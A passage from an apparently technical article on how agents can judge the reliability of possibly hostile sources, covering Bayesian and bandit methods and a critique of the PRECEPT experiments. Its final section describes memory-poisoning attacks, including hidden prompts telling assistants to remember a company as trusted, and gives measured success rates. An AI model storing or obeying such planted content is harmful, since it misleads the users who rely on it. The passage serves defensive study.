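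| Lies checked | Mean from Beta(5, 5) | Probability that the source is hostile | Reliability from the two explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.998 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

An agent that compares the two explanations starts with far more trust in the source than one using the Beta estimate, but comes to distrust it sooner. However, its reliability estimate cannot fall below 0.10, the lowest value either explanation allows, even though the source is never right. The comparison does worse with a source that is right 60 per cent of the time. Three of every five claims are then evidence of honesty and only two of hostility, so the agent becomes certain that the source is honest and settles on a reliability of 0.9. The Beta estimate would slowly approach 0.6.

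The two methods therefore suit different purposes. Telling a mostly honest source from a mostly dishonest one takes a handful of checks. Measuring a reliability of 0.8 to within about 0.05 takes 64 checks, since the standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 64) = 0.05. At two checks a year, the shipping agent would need 32 years to make that many.

A constant liar is also useful once the agent has identified it. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better from the endorsements of five experts at an invented news station. At a helpful station, each expert endorsed the better policy 75 per cent of the time. At an "opposite" station, each did so 25 per cent of the time, which is equally informative if the listener reverses the advice. Experts at a third station endorsed at random. Those at a fourth, biased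 station endorsed blue 90 per cent of the time when blue was better and 50 per cent of the time when green was better. If three of the five experts at the biased station endorse blue, Bayes' rule gives only a 0.19 probability that blue is better, because more of them would usually have endorsed it if it were.

People initially assumed that stations were helpful, but they generally learned to tell them apart. They had trouble detecting the bias when they received unreliable feedback on which policy was better. A hostile source would therefore do more lasting damage by being wrong in a way that is harder to reverse than by lying all the time.

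### Conditions for consistency

A method is consistent if its estimate approaches the true value as the number of observations grows without limit. For the Beta-Bernoulli model, this requires that:

- the agent never stops checking the source's claims;
- the checked claims are typical of those the agent will rely on;
- each check gives the right result, or the agent knows how often checks are wrong and corrects for it;
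- the prior doesn't rule out the true reliability, which no Beta distribution does for values between 0 and 1;
- the source's reliability stays the same.

Without independent checks, even unlimited reports may not settle a belief. Suppose a website sends 100 reports on whether port A is open, and 90 of them say it is. The agent initially considers both answers equally likely and gives the website a 0.8 probability of being honest. Either the website is honest and the port is open, or the website is hostile and the port is closed. Both explanations predict 90 reports of "open", so the agent's belief that the port is open stays at 0.8 however many more reports arrive. As with two sources that only ever disagree, the agent needs outside evidence.

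An adversary can't easily stop an agent from checking its claims, but it can violate the other conditions. It can change its reliability once the agent trusts it, or make the claims that get checked unlike the ones that matter.

### A source that earns trust before lying

Suppose a source starts at Beta(5, 5) and makes 100 true reports, which gives Beta(105, 5) and a mean of 0.95. If it then begins to lie, the mean falls to one half only after 100 lies, at Beta(105, 105), because each lie offsets one true report.

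A second source can shorten this. Suppose only two ports are possible, the log starts at Beta(5, 3), and nobody has checked it before the lies begin. Each lie then adds a success to the log and a failure to the hostile source, and the log has the higher mean after 13 lies.

A forgetting factor also helps. With a factor of 0.95 and a long honest record, the mean after n lies is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below one half at the 14th lie. But after a long run of lies, 14 true reports bring the mean back above one half, because the agent forgets old lies at the same rate as old truths.

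An adversary that knows the agent's rule can exploit this further. Suppose there are two possible ports and the agent follows the source only when its mean is above one half. After the 14th lie the mean is 0.488. The source then tells the truth, which the agent rejects, and the mean rises to 0.513. The source lies next, the agent follows it, and the mean falls back to 0.488. If the source keeps alternating, the agent makes a mistake every time, even though its estimate stays close to 0.5, the share of the source's claims that are true.

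A better model allows for an honest source turning hostile. Take the earlier comparison between sources that are right 90 and 10 per cent of the time, and add a 1 per cent chance before each claim that an honest source has changed sides. The probability of hostility before the next claim then never falls below 1 per cent, however long the honest record. One false claim raises it to 0.09 and a second to 0.51. The agent loses trust after two false claims instead of 14 or 100, but it will raise some false alarms, because an honest source gets both of any two given claims wrong 1 per cent of the time.

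### Why a hostile source tells the truth

Economists have studied this kind of deception since the 1980s. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models an agent deciding whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on persuasion, describes the set-up. A sender gives advice a fixed number of times, and sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Because the receiver can judge the sender's motives only by its actions, even an enemy may tell the truth to look like a friend. Sobel also describes when a sender benefits from exploiting its reputation.

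For example, suppose a website advises the shipping agent on 100 bookings with $1,000 at stake in each, then on one with $50,000 at stake, and the agent will ignore the website after its first lie. An adversary who runs the website gains far more by telling the truth 100 times and lying about the last booking than by lying at once.

In this case, the 100 true reports give no evidence about the website's motives, because a friendly website and a hostile one would both have made them. If one website in 20 is hostile, the probability that the last report is a lie is still 0.05. An agent that starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and counts successes would estimate it at 0.01. With $50,000 at stake, the expected loss is $2,500 at the correct probability and about $500 at the wrong one, so if confirming with the port costs $2,000, only an agent using the correct probability will do it.

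True reports are evidence of good motives only to the extent that an enemy might have lied. If an enemy would have lied in 20 per cent of the early bookings, each true report multiplies the odds that the source is a friend by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and ten true reports multiply them by 9.3. This fits Sobel's conclusion that a source becomes credible by giving information that is valuable as well as accurate.

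The strategy works only if the agent is unsure of the source's motives, since the agent would ignore a known enemy. Even a little doubt can be enough. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) re-examined a business game with a fixed number of rounds, in which players had no reason to build a reputation if everyone knew everyone's payoffs. Adding a little uncertainty about those payoffs made a reputation worth building.

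Axelrod's *The rational timing of surprise* (1979) considers when a government should use a resource that can produce a surprise, such as a double agent or a cracked code. Using the resource risks exposing it, so the government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. An adversarial source that has earned an agent's trust faces a similar choice about when to tell its first lie. The agent should therefore expect that lie when the stakes are unusually high, which is when the source's record on earlier checks is least informative.

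This applies mainly to sources that can respond to events, such as a website or another agent. Someone who writes a false manual can't see which bookings are valuable before choosing which pages to falsify, but can still put the lies where they are likely to do the most harm.

### When a correct report should lower trust

Some sources want one particular outcome. A port operator, for example, might always report that its terminal is open in order to attract business. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analyses advisers of this kind. A good adviser reports what it observes, which is right with probability γ. A bad one always recommends the same thing. Let λ be the probability that the adviser is good, and suppose that both answers are equally likely at the start. In the last round, when neither adviser has a reputation to protect, the probability that the favoured answer is right after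 the adviser recommends it is:

(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

If λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, a report of "open" makes it 77 per cent likely that the terminal is open. Only a good adviser could report "closed", so that report makes it 90 per cent likely that the terminal is closed.

A correct report should also sometimes lower the agent's trust in its source. A good operator reports "open" for an open terminal 90 per cent of the time, and a bad one always does. A correct report of "open" therefore lowers the probability that the operator is good from 0.80 to 0.78, while a false one lowers it to 0.29. A Beta count would wrongly raise the agent's trust after the correct report, because it would record a success. Keeping separate rates for false claims and omissions avoids this error, because a correct report of "open" leaves the false-claim rate unchanged.

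Morris also shows that scoring can give an honest source a reason to lie. Bad advisers recommend their favoured answer more often than good ones do, so anyone who recommends it loses reputation, even if the advice turns out to be right. A good adviser who wants the receiver to listen in future may then avoid a true but suspicious recommendation. If future influence matters enough to the good adviser, its messages convey no information. An honest port operator that knew how the agent scored it might report "closed" when the terminal was open. The agent can keep its scores private as a precaution, although a source can partly infer them from the agent's choices.

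### An accurate estimate that gives no protection

A source can also mislead an agent without changing its overall reliability. Suppose a website advises on 100 bookings. A mistake would cost $1,000 in 95 of them and $50,000 in the other five. The website gives false advice on those five and accurate advice on the rest. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and an agent that checks everything will estimate its reliability correctly.

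If the errors had fallen at random, the expected loss would have been 5 per cent of the $345,000 at stake, or $17,250. The actual loss is $250,000. More checks of the same kind would not help, because they measure the source's reliability on an average claim, and that estimate is already right. The agent needs to know how reliable the source is on valuable claims.

The obvious remedy is to keep a separate estimate for high-stakes claims. If that estimate starts at Beta(1, 1), the first costly lie lowers its mean to 0.33, and the agent stops relying on the website for valuable bookings, losing $50,000 instead of $250,000.

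Partial pooling, which uses a source's record on other claims as the prior for a new kind of claim, would undo most of this benefit. With a prior worth ten observations and a mean of 0.95, the high-stakes estimate would still be 0.63 after all five lies. A developer can avoid this by pooling in one direction only, so that lies about cheap bookings lower trust in the source on valuable ones but true reports don't raise it.

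Separate estimates don't prevent the first costly lie, and a source that knows the dividing line can lie just below it. If "high stakes" begins at $10,000, the source can tell the truth above that figure and lie about bookings worth $9,900. It might also lie only about certain cargoes or seasons, which the developer may not have thought to estimate separately.

### Limits on exposure

A limit on exposure restricts how much the agent can lose by trusting a source, even if the reliability estimate is wrong. The agent decides how much to risk on a claim separately from how far to believe it. Atakan et al. (2020) give the example of an investor who first decides how much to save and then how to allocate the savings.

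The simplest limit is a maximum loss above which the agent must confirm a claim independently. If a hostile source would save its lies for valuable bookings, the relevant probability of a lie is the probability that the source is hostile. The agent should then check whenever:

possible loss > cost of a check / probability that the source is hostile

If checking costs $2,000 and there is a 5 per cent chance that the source is hostile, the most the agent should risk losing without a check is $40,000. The confirmation has to reach the agent by a route the source doesn't control, so calling the port on a number from the hostile website would achieve nothing.

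A maximum for each booking doesn't stop a source from causing many smaller losses, so the agent can also keep a running budget. Suppose each booking puts $1,000 at risk and an honest source is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so it costs $50 per booking on average. The agent gives the source a budget of $5,000, subtracts every loss, and adds $75 after each booking without letting the budget exceed $5,000. If the possible loss on a booking is more than the remaining budget, the agent checks the source's claim first. An honest source would rarely run out. A hostile one could cause losses of at most $12,500 over 100 bookings, whatever the order of its truths and lies, compared with $100,000 if it always lied and the agent always believed it.

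The agent can also start with small stakes and raise them as the source proves reliable, but if it raises them too fast, an enemy gains by waiting to lie. Suppose the enemy can lie only once before the agent stops listening, and after each booking there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent will still use the source for the next one. Waiting is worthwhile if 0.9 times the next stake is more than the present one. If stakes rise by 10 per cent each time, 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99, so the enemy does best to lie at once, when little is at stake. If they rise by 20 per cent, 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08, so the enemy does better to wait.

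At 10 per cent growth, going from $1,000 to $50,000 takes 42 increases. A busy booking agent could make that many in a week, but the shipping agent would need more than 20 years to make them for port closures. The method also fails against an enemy that is almost certain to be consulted again, since that enemy loses very little by waiting.

Random checks before acting are useful when confirming every valuable claim is impractical. If the agent confirms a share q of such claims, chosen so that the source can't predict them, and stops trusting the source at the first lie it catches this way, the expected number of successful lies is (1 − q)/q. Checking half the claims allows one successful lie on average, and checking 90 per cent allows 0.11. If the agent also stops trusting the source after a lie that succeeds, at most one lie can succeed.

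The shipping agent rarely handles valuable bookings during closures, and asking the port about one takes little effort relative to the booking's value. The agent should therefore confirm every such booking with the port and use budgets for routine claims.

### What a regret bound promises

An agent that can't estimate every source accurately may still be able to limit its mistakes. Regret measures how much an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. If the best source is right with probability 0.8 and the agent follows one that is right with probability 0.5, that choice adds 0.3 to its expected regret. The total over T decisions is:

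expected regret = Σ (gap between the best source and source i) × (expected number of times the agent follows source i)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per decision approaches zero. The agent eventually does about as well as if it had known the best source from the start.

Shahmansoori states that Thompson sampling in PRECEPT has expected regret of √(T log T), up to a constant factor, and credits the result to "Agrawal and Goyal, 2012". Two papers fit that citation, and *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) lists both under 2012.

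Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved bounds that depend on how far apart the options are. With two options and a gap of Δ, regret is of order:

ln T / Δ + 1 / Δ³

This grows slowly with T, but the second term is 8,000 when the gap is 0.05, so the guarantee is weak when the sources are nearly equal.

The bound that Shahmansoori quotes comes from the second paper, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*. Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved there that with N options, regret is at most of order √(NT ln T), whatever the gaps between the options' expected rewards. With two sources, N is constant, so the bound becomes order √(T ln T), the form in PRECEPT. Agrawal and Goyal's earlier results implied a gap-free bound of only order T^(2/3). No algorithm can do better than order √(NT) in the worst case, so the new bound is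 within a factor of order √(ln T) of the best possible.

The second paper also has a sharper result when the gap in accuracy between sources is known. If two sources are right 80 and 50 per cent of the time, the result's main term over T decisions is about 1.34 × ln T, or roughly nine extra mistakes in 1,000 decisions. At 80 and 75 per cent, the same term is 47, barely below the 50 extra mistakes expected from always following the worse source.

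Both papers make the same assumptions:

- Each option's rewards come from a distribution that is unknown but never changes.
- Rewards from the same option are independent of one another and of the agent's use of other options.
- The agent sees the reward immediately after each choice.
- For rewards of 0 or 1, every option starts at Beta(1, 1), and the agent updates only the option it chose, using the reward it saw.

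An adversarial source breaks the first two assumptions because it can choose each claim in response to the agent's past decisions. Shahmansoori partly recognises this and claims the bound only for periods when reliability is constant. But PRECEPT also starts from stronger priors, and by default it compares mean reliabilities weighted by confidence instead of drawing at random. If it rewards whichever source wins a conflict, as one passage describes, its updates don't use the outcomes that the proofs require. The published bound therefore doesn't show that PRECEPT will make few mistakes.

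Delayed results violate the third assumption, although this may matter less. Agrawal and Goyal cite experiments in which Thompson sampling performed better than other methods when results were delayed. They suggest that random choices make an agent less likely to get stuck on an early mistake while it waits.

Even when every assumption holds, the bound is not very informative for short records. With two sources and 20 closures, √(NT ln T) is about 11 before multiplying by the unknown constant, and regret cannot exceed 20 anyway.

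### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm makes no assumption about how sources choose their claims. Each source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the agent adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the one with the largest total. It then checks every source's claim and halves the weight of each source that was wrong.

If there are N sources and the best one makes m mistakes, the agent makes at most:

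2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

The bound follows from how much each mistake reduces the total weight. When the agent makes a mistake, the answer it chose had at least as much weight as the right answer, so at least half the total weight was on wrong answers. Halving the weight on wrong answers leaves at most three quarters of the total. After M mistakes, the total is at most N × (3/4)ᴹ. The best source has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which can't exceed the total. Solving for M gives the bound, where the factor 1/log₂(4/3) is about 2.41.

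Suppose the agent checks the manual, the log and a website for a port at each of 100 closures, and the most accurate source is wrong four times. The agent makes at most 13 mistakes, even if an adversary controls the other two sources and knows the algorithm. Adding 997 fake websites at the start would raise the limit only to 33, whereas a simple majority vote would follow the fakes every time.

The guarantee limits the agent's mistakes relative to those of the best source, so it is weak when every source is poor. If the better of two sources is wrong 20 times in 100, the guarantee allows up to 50 mistakes. In the worst case, any deterministic rule makes about twice as many mistakes as the best source. If two sources always name different ports and an adversary makes the agent's choice wrong every time, one source is still right at least half the time, so the agent makes at least twice as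 many mistakes as that source.

The agent can reduce this factor by following one source at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.39m + 2 ln N. In the example with 20 mistakes, the limit falls from 50 to 29. This bound requires the sources to commit to their claims before the agent chooses which one to follow.

The agent can also include a safe default among its sources, such as a port that accepts almost anything at a higher price. The bound then limits how many more mistakes the agent makes than the default would, even if all the other sources are hostile.

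### Scoring every source

Weighted majority requires the agent to find out whether every source was right each time. Thompson sampling needs only the result of the source the agent followed, so its estimates of the other sources' reliability can become outdated.

Suppose several ports may accept the cargo and the log is right 60 per cent of the time. An attacker tampers with the manual, so it is wrong the first five times the agent follows it. The publisher then repairs the manual, and it is always right afterwards. Under Thompson sampling, the five failures leave the agent's estimate of the manual's reliability at Beta(1, 6). If the agent has a long record for the log, its draws for the log stay close to 0.6. A draw for the manual exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.4⁶, or about 0.004, so the agent will wait an average of 244 conflicts before it tries the manual again. An attacker can therefore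 make an agent avoid a good source by briefly corrupting that source.

If the agent checks both sources at every conflict, the manual's mean reaches 0.6 after eight successes. Weighted majority would take about as long, assuming the log was wrong in two of the first five conflicts. Most of the advantage here comes from scoring both sources, so the shipping agent would gain more from checking every port its sources name than from changing its algorithm.

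With four ports, that means asking port B even after port A has refused. Other algorithms can handle adversarial sources when the agent sees only the result of its own choice, but their guarantees allow more mistakes.

The basic bound also counts all mistakes equally, so a source can still cause large losses by lying only about valuable bookings. The random version can bound the money lost instead if the agent reduces a source's weight in proportion to the loss its claim would have caused, halving it for the largest possible loss. The agent's expected loss is then at most 1.39 times that of the best source, plus 2 ln N times the largest possible loss. With three sources and bookings of up to $50,000, the second term is about $110,000. If the agent confirms every claim that puts more than $1,000 at risk, that term falls to about $2,200, plus the cost of the checks.

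## Tests with false documentation and a changed environment

If an agent breaks the assumptions behind a regret bound, the bound can't show how well the agent handles false documentation. Shahmansoori also tested PRECEPT in simulations, including one where every document was wrong and another where the right answers changed after the agent had learned them.

### False documentation

The test with false documents, Experiment 6 in the paper, used two kinds of task. In the logistics tasks, the agent chose one of four ports. In the integration tasks, it chose one of 15 software services to connect to, only two of which were ever right. Each task presented a combination of five conditions. A program assigned the right answer to each combination arbitrarily, so the agent had to learn the answers by trying rather than by reasoning about ships or software.

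Each run had four combinations in logistics and six in integration. The agent saw each combination three times in training and once in the test, with up to four retries per task. Shahmansoori ran every system on GPT-4o-mini with ten random seeds, with and without the false documents. For each combination, the false documents recommended a real option that was wrong in that case, because agents easily ignore options that don't exist.

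The two baselines were improved versions of earlier methods. Full Reflexion writes a comment on each failure and reads it before later attempts, and ExpeL draws general lessons from past tasks. Neither detects conflicts between sources. The figures are percentages of test tasks, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Task | Measure | Documents | PRECEPT | Full Reflexion | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
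| Integration | First try | None | 85.0 ± 8.8 | 38.3 ± 9.8 | 50.0 ± 0.0 |
| Integration | First try | False | 80.0 ± 9.4 | 38.3 ± 8.0 | 46.7 ± 5.0 |
| Integration | After retries | None | 88.3 ± 9.8 | 48.3 ± 3.8 | 50.0 ± 0.0 |
| Integration | After retries | False | 81.7 ± 8.8 | 43.3 ± 8.3 | 48.3 ± 3.8 |
| Logistics | First try | None | 97.5 ± 2.5 | 57.5 ± 18.9 | 85.0 ± 15.0 |
| Logistics | First try | False | 92.5 ± 7.5 | 60.0 ± 12.5 | 85.0 ± 12.5 |
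| Logistics | After retries | None | 97.5 ± 2.5 | 87.5 ± 12.5 | 97.5 ± 2.5 |
| Logistics | After retries | False | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 85.0 ± 12.5 | 95.0 ± 5.0 |

PRECEPT's first-try success fell by five percentage points in both domains, or three tasks out of 60 in integration and two out of 40 in logistics. The confidence intervals overlap. An experiment would need about 900 tasks with false documents and 900 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 85 to 80 per cent.

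In logistics, PRECEPT solved every task after retries when it had false documents, but failed one when it had none. Shahmansoori suggests that the false documents activated the conflict detector, which gave the agent another way to recover. A difference of one task in 40 is too small to support that explanation.

Retries also make the perfect score less impressive. PRECEPT's software blocks options that have already failed, so an agent with four ports and five attempts can find the right port by elimination. The three logistics tasks that failed at first all succeeded on the next attempt, which would happen only once in 27 times if the agent picked at random from the remaining ports. But an agent that tried the log's port after the manual's port failed could do equally well without estimating either source's reliability.

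PRECEPT's large lead over the baselines came mostly from storing the answer to each exact combination and looking it up, whereas the baselines rely on the language model to interpret written lessons. On integration tasks, it led Full Reflexion on first tries by 46.7 points without false documents and by 41.7 points with them. Shahmansoori did not test PRECEPT on false documents with its conflict handling switched off, so the experiment doesn't show how much the conflict handling helped.

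### What moved the reliability estimates

Shahmansoori reports between 73 and 472 conflicts in each run with false documents, all resolved in favor of experience. By the end, the estimated reliability of static knowledge fell to between 0.01 and 0.06, and that of experience rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. Shahmansoori presents this as confirmation that the estimates converge as Bayesian theory predicts.

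However, the number of conflicts is enough to produce these figures. If experience wins n conflicts in a row, the self-confirming update described earlier, which rewards whichever source the agent chose, gives means of 5/(10 + n) for static knowledge and (5 + n)/(8 + n) for experience:

| Conflicts | Static knowledge | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 5/83 = 0.06 | 78/81 = 0.96 |
| 472 | 5/482 = 0.01 | 477/480 = 0.99 |

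Updating on verified outcomes would give the same figures if experience had been right in every conflict. The match alone therefore can't show which kind of update PRECEPT used, but other results in the paper suggest it was the self-confirming one.

The runs had more conflicts than results to check them against. An integration run had 24 tasks, including training, and at most five attempts at each, so the agent saw at most 120 results. A logistics run had at most 80. If each result had changed the counts once, the mean for static knowledge could not have fallen below 5/130, or about 0.04. To reach 0.01, PRECEPT must have either updated without a result or counted the same result several times. Repeated counting is possible because one task can retrieve several pairs of conflicting items, but it would treat copies of one observation as independent evidence.

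The estimates also imply that experience was almost never wrong. In the run with 73 conflicts, a single failure would have lowered the mean for experience to 77/81, or 0.95, which is below the reported range. Yet in integration the agent got 20 per cent of test tasks wrong at the first attempt. Some of those errors may have come from the language model rather than the stored experience, but an outcome-based estimate would probably have recorded at least a few failures.

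In the runs without documents, the estimated reliability of experience stayed at exactly 0.625, its starting value, even though the agent used its experience throughout and saw whether each attempt worked. Results alone therefore didn't change the estimate, which moved only when there was a conflict.

The paper describes both kinds of update, so its wording doesn't settle the matter. Shahmansoori's account of the agent's recovery doesn't settle it either. In that account, the agent follows the false advice, fails, and then trusts static knowledge less, but no conflict was ever resolved in favor of static knowledge. The agent may have followed the false advice before it had any experience to weigh against it, or the model may have read the document and followed it anyway.

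Shahmansoori has published the code and the records of the runs, so a developer can settle this directly by finding the function in the conflict-resolution module that changes the counts and checking what calls it. If the code calls it after an attempt and passes in whether each source's claim was right, the update uses outcomes. If the code calls it as soon as the agent resolves a conflict and passes in only the winner, the update is self-confirming. The test with reversed results described earlier would confirm the answer.

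### Alternatives that the design can't rule out

Experiment 6 had no condition in which the documents were right. A rule that always preferred experience would also have resolved every conflict correctly, without estimating or updating reliability, and so would a self-confirming update. The results show that PRECEPT can ignore documents that are always wrong, but not that it can learn which documents to ignore.

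The runs without documents are also a weak test of the detector, which compares static items with experience. Those 20 runs had no static items to compare, yet Shahmansoori counts the absence of conflicts in them as support for the detector. Measuring false alarms would have required true documents that agreed with the agent's experience.

The results also provide no evidence about Thompson sampling, which the paper credits with leading the agent towards the right answers. With the starting counts, a random draw would favour static knowledge in 28.6 per cent of first conflicts. The probability that static knowledge would lose the first conflict in all 20 runs is therefore 0.714²⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. PRECEPT almost certainly chose by a fixed comparison instead, such as its default rule. If so, the agent never explored the losing source, and the experiment couldn't show whether exploration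 helps.

### When experience goes out of date

Experiment 7 reversed the problem by making the agent's own rules wrong. After training, Shahmansoori changed the program that assigned the answers, which altered more than 93 per cent of them. The agent wasn't told. It then met each combination four times, with up to three retries each time. These are the first-try success rates in logistics:

| Encounter after the change | PRECEPT | Full Reflexion | ExpeL |
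|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3% | 40.0% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 43.7% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 43.8% | 77.1% |

PRECEPT started below both baselines because it followed its old rules more closely. In a companion experiment where the answers stayed the same, it scored 88.5 per cent at the first encounter, so the change lowered its score by about 60 points, compared with 18 for Full Reflexion and 33 for ExpeL. Xu and colleagues cite a smaller drop, of 11 to 14 points, among agents that reused stored workflows after a web interface changed.

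PRECEPT then recovered fastest, but its final lead over ExpeL is uncertain. Two runs were missing data at the fourth encounter, which left eight runs, and both systems' confidence intervals extended about 30 percentage points either side. PRECEPT's lead over Full Reflexion was statistically significant. In integration, PRECEPT rose from 37.5 to 60.7 per cent and finished well ahead of both ExpeL and Full Reflexion.

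PRECEPT's scores of 28.3 and 37.5 per cent at the first encounter are hard to reconcile with Shahmansoori's report that more than 93 per cent of the answers had changed. If that many had changed, an agent that always applied its old rules would have been right less than 7 per cent of the time. Either PRECEPT often set the old rule aside or had no rule for the combination it was given, or fewer answers changed than Shahmansoori reports.

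### The two-failure rule

PRECEPT handles outdated rules separately from source reliability. Each learned rule has a failure count and a confidence that starts at 1. Each failure adds 1 to the count and halves the confidence. Each success resets the count to zero and adds 0.25 to the confidence, up to a maximum of 1. After two failures in a row, the software deletes the rule permanently. It also rebuilds the model's instructions from the current list of rules, so deleted rules no longer appear there.

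If the shipping agent had learned "use port B when the usual port closes", the first refusal at port B would lower the rule's confidence to 0.5 and the second would delete it, even after 100 successes. An ordinary Beta count with 100 successes would barely move. The rule therefore adapts quickly, but it can discard good knowledge. If a correct rule fails by chance with probability f each time, the average number of uses before two failures in a row is:

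(1 + f) / f²

That is 420 uses when f is 0.05 and 30 when it is 0.2. The shipping agent would take decades to delete a good rule about closures by accident, while a busy booking agent could do it within days. An unreliable rule can also last too long. One that fails at random half the time survives six uses on average, and one that alternates between success and failure is never deleted.

Shahmansoori calculates that an outdated rule has only a 0.25 per cent chance of surviving two encounters, by assuming that the agent notices 95 per cent of failures and multiplying 0.05 by 0.05. But this is the probability of missing both failures. PRECEPT deletes a rule only after noticing two failures, so the rule survives if the agent misses either one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. The paper uses the same formula to claim a 64-fold advantage over written reflections, assuming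 that agents using them notice 60 per cent of failures. Correcting the formula reduces the advantage to less than sevenfold. Shahmansoori assumed both detection rates rather than measuring them.

Deletion may have contributed little to the recovery in logistics. PRECEPT solved 72.7 per cent of tasks after retries at the first encounter, and the same share on the first try at the second. The simplest explanation is that a successful retry immediately replaced the old rule, before it could fail at a second encounter. In integration, no retry succeeded at the first encounter, but some did at the second, when a rule that failed once per encounter would reach the limit. Shahmansoori didn't vary the limit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of deletion from that of replacement.

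Deleting a rule also leaves the reliability estimate for the source unchanged. Suppose an agent finished Experiment 6, and then the publisher corrected the manual while the agent's own experience went out of date. Because PRECEPT's source counts have no forgetting factor, the manual would need between 75 and 474 successes in a row, depending on the run, to overtake experience, even if the agent checked both sources at every conflict. Nobody has tested false documentation and a changed environment together.

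### A test that would tell the rules apart

A better test needs documents that are sometimes right. Suppose only two ports are possible, the manual and the log always disagree, and the agent follows the source with the higher mean, starting from PRECEPT's counts. The table gives the number of correct choices in 20 conflicts. In the last column, the manual was wrong in 20 earlier conflicts, and a new edition is right in the next 20.

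| Rule | Manual always wrong | Manual always right | Manual corrected after 20 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the log | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward the source that wins | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Update on verified outcomes | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Update on verified outcomes, with a forgetting factor of 0.9 | 20 | 19 | 13 |

The first column is the design of Experiment 6, where all four rules do equally well. The second column shows whether an agent learns from outcomes, and the third shows whether it can change its mind. Swapping the two sources' starting counts would separate the first two rules, because an agent that rewards the winner would then follow the manual every time. These differences are large enough to show up in a few runs.

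The documents should also include true statements that only seem to conflict with the log, such as a rule for another cargo or a rounded clearance time. Any conflict the detector reports between these statements and the log is a false alarm. Running each version again with conflict handling switched off would show what the detector and the estimates add.

Only part of the environment should change. In Experiment 7, nearly every answer changed, so an agent that erased its whole memory after the first failure would have lost almost nothing. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark whose unannounced changes invalidate only some of what an agent has learned. The benchmark also limits exploration, so the agent has to reuse what still works and choose what to recheck.

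That benchmark scores the agent's saved experience as well as its task performance, because an agent can find a file's new location, finish the task and leave the old location in memory. Agents that interacted more after a change didn't always try to update their memory more often. For the shipping agent, a tester could change which port is correct for half the closures, then count how many outdated rules remain in memory and how many valid ones the agent has deleted.

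The agent should build its own experience, because Xu and colleagues found that handwritten histories changed the measured harm from outdated experience. They also recorded whether the agent checked its environment before reusing what it had learned, which distinguishes an agent that notices a change from one that guesses correctly. Some changes should be indirect, like those in the test by Chao and colleagues, where a new fact undermines an old memory without contradicting it.

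## Poisoned experience and forged signs of reliability

In Shahmansoori's test with false documents, an agent could do well just by preferring its own experience. But that preference helps an attacker who can get false claims into the agent's log. This attack, called memory poisoning, can affect the agent long after it reads the original text, because it later retrieves the false claim as something it already knows.

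Suppose the log was right in 20 checked closures that the manual didn't cover. Its reliability estimate has risen from Beta(5, 3) to Beta(25, 3), with a mean of 0.89, while the manual's is still Beta(5, 5). The agent applies the log's estimate, which is based on honest entries, to planted entries too. If a planted entry names port B and the manual correctly names port A, an agent choosing between the two gives port B a probability of 0.89. Even if the agent checks every conflict, the log has to be wrong eight times in a row before the manual has the higher mean.

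An attacker could also plant false results. If the software counted ten invented port bookings as successes, a log at Beta(5, 3) would rise to Beta(15, 3), with a mean of 0.83.

### How false claims enter an agent's memory

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without direct access to it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways in which text from a web page, email or tool can become a stored memory. The agent may obey an instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy of saving useful facts, summarise a long session, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

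A false entry can look like a record of past success, leading the agent to imitate it. Some agents also treat every step that ran without an error as validated, so each error-free use of a poisoned procedure increases the agent's trust in it. This resembles the self-confirming update, except that an attacker chose the starting belief.

### How common and effective poisoning is

Companies already try to influence assistants' memories for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that attempted this. Many were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Such a prompt can falsify the assistant's estimate of the company's reliability directly, without having to make any particular claim believable. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and their effectiveness varied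 between assistants and over time.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents and found that about 50 per cent of poisoning attempts succeeded on average. Agents that stored and retrieved memories more readily were easier to poison.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured what happens afterwards by adding one malicious instruction to a tool's output, then having the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, on 93 sequences of related tasks. A run counts as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. The last column gives results for instructions that another model had refined for each memory system.

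| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Affected runs | Affected runs, refined instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

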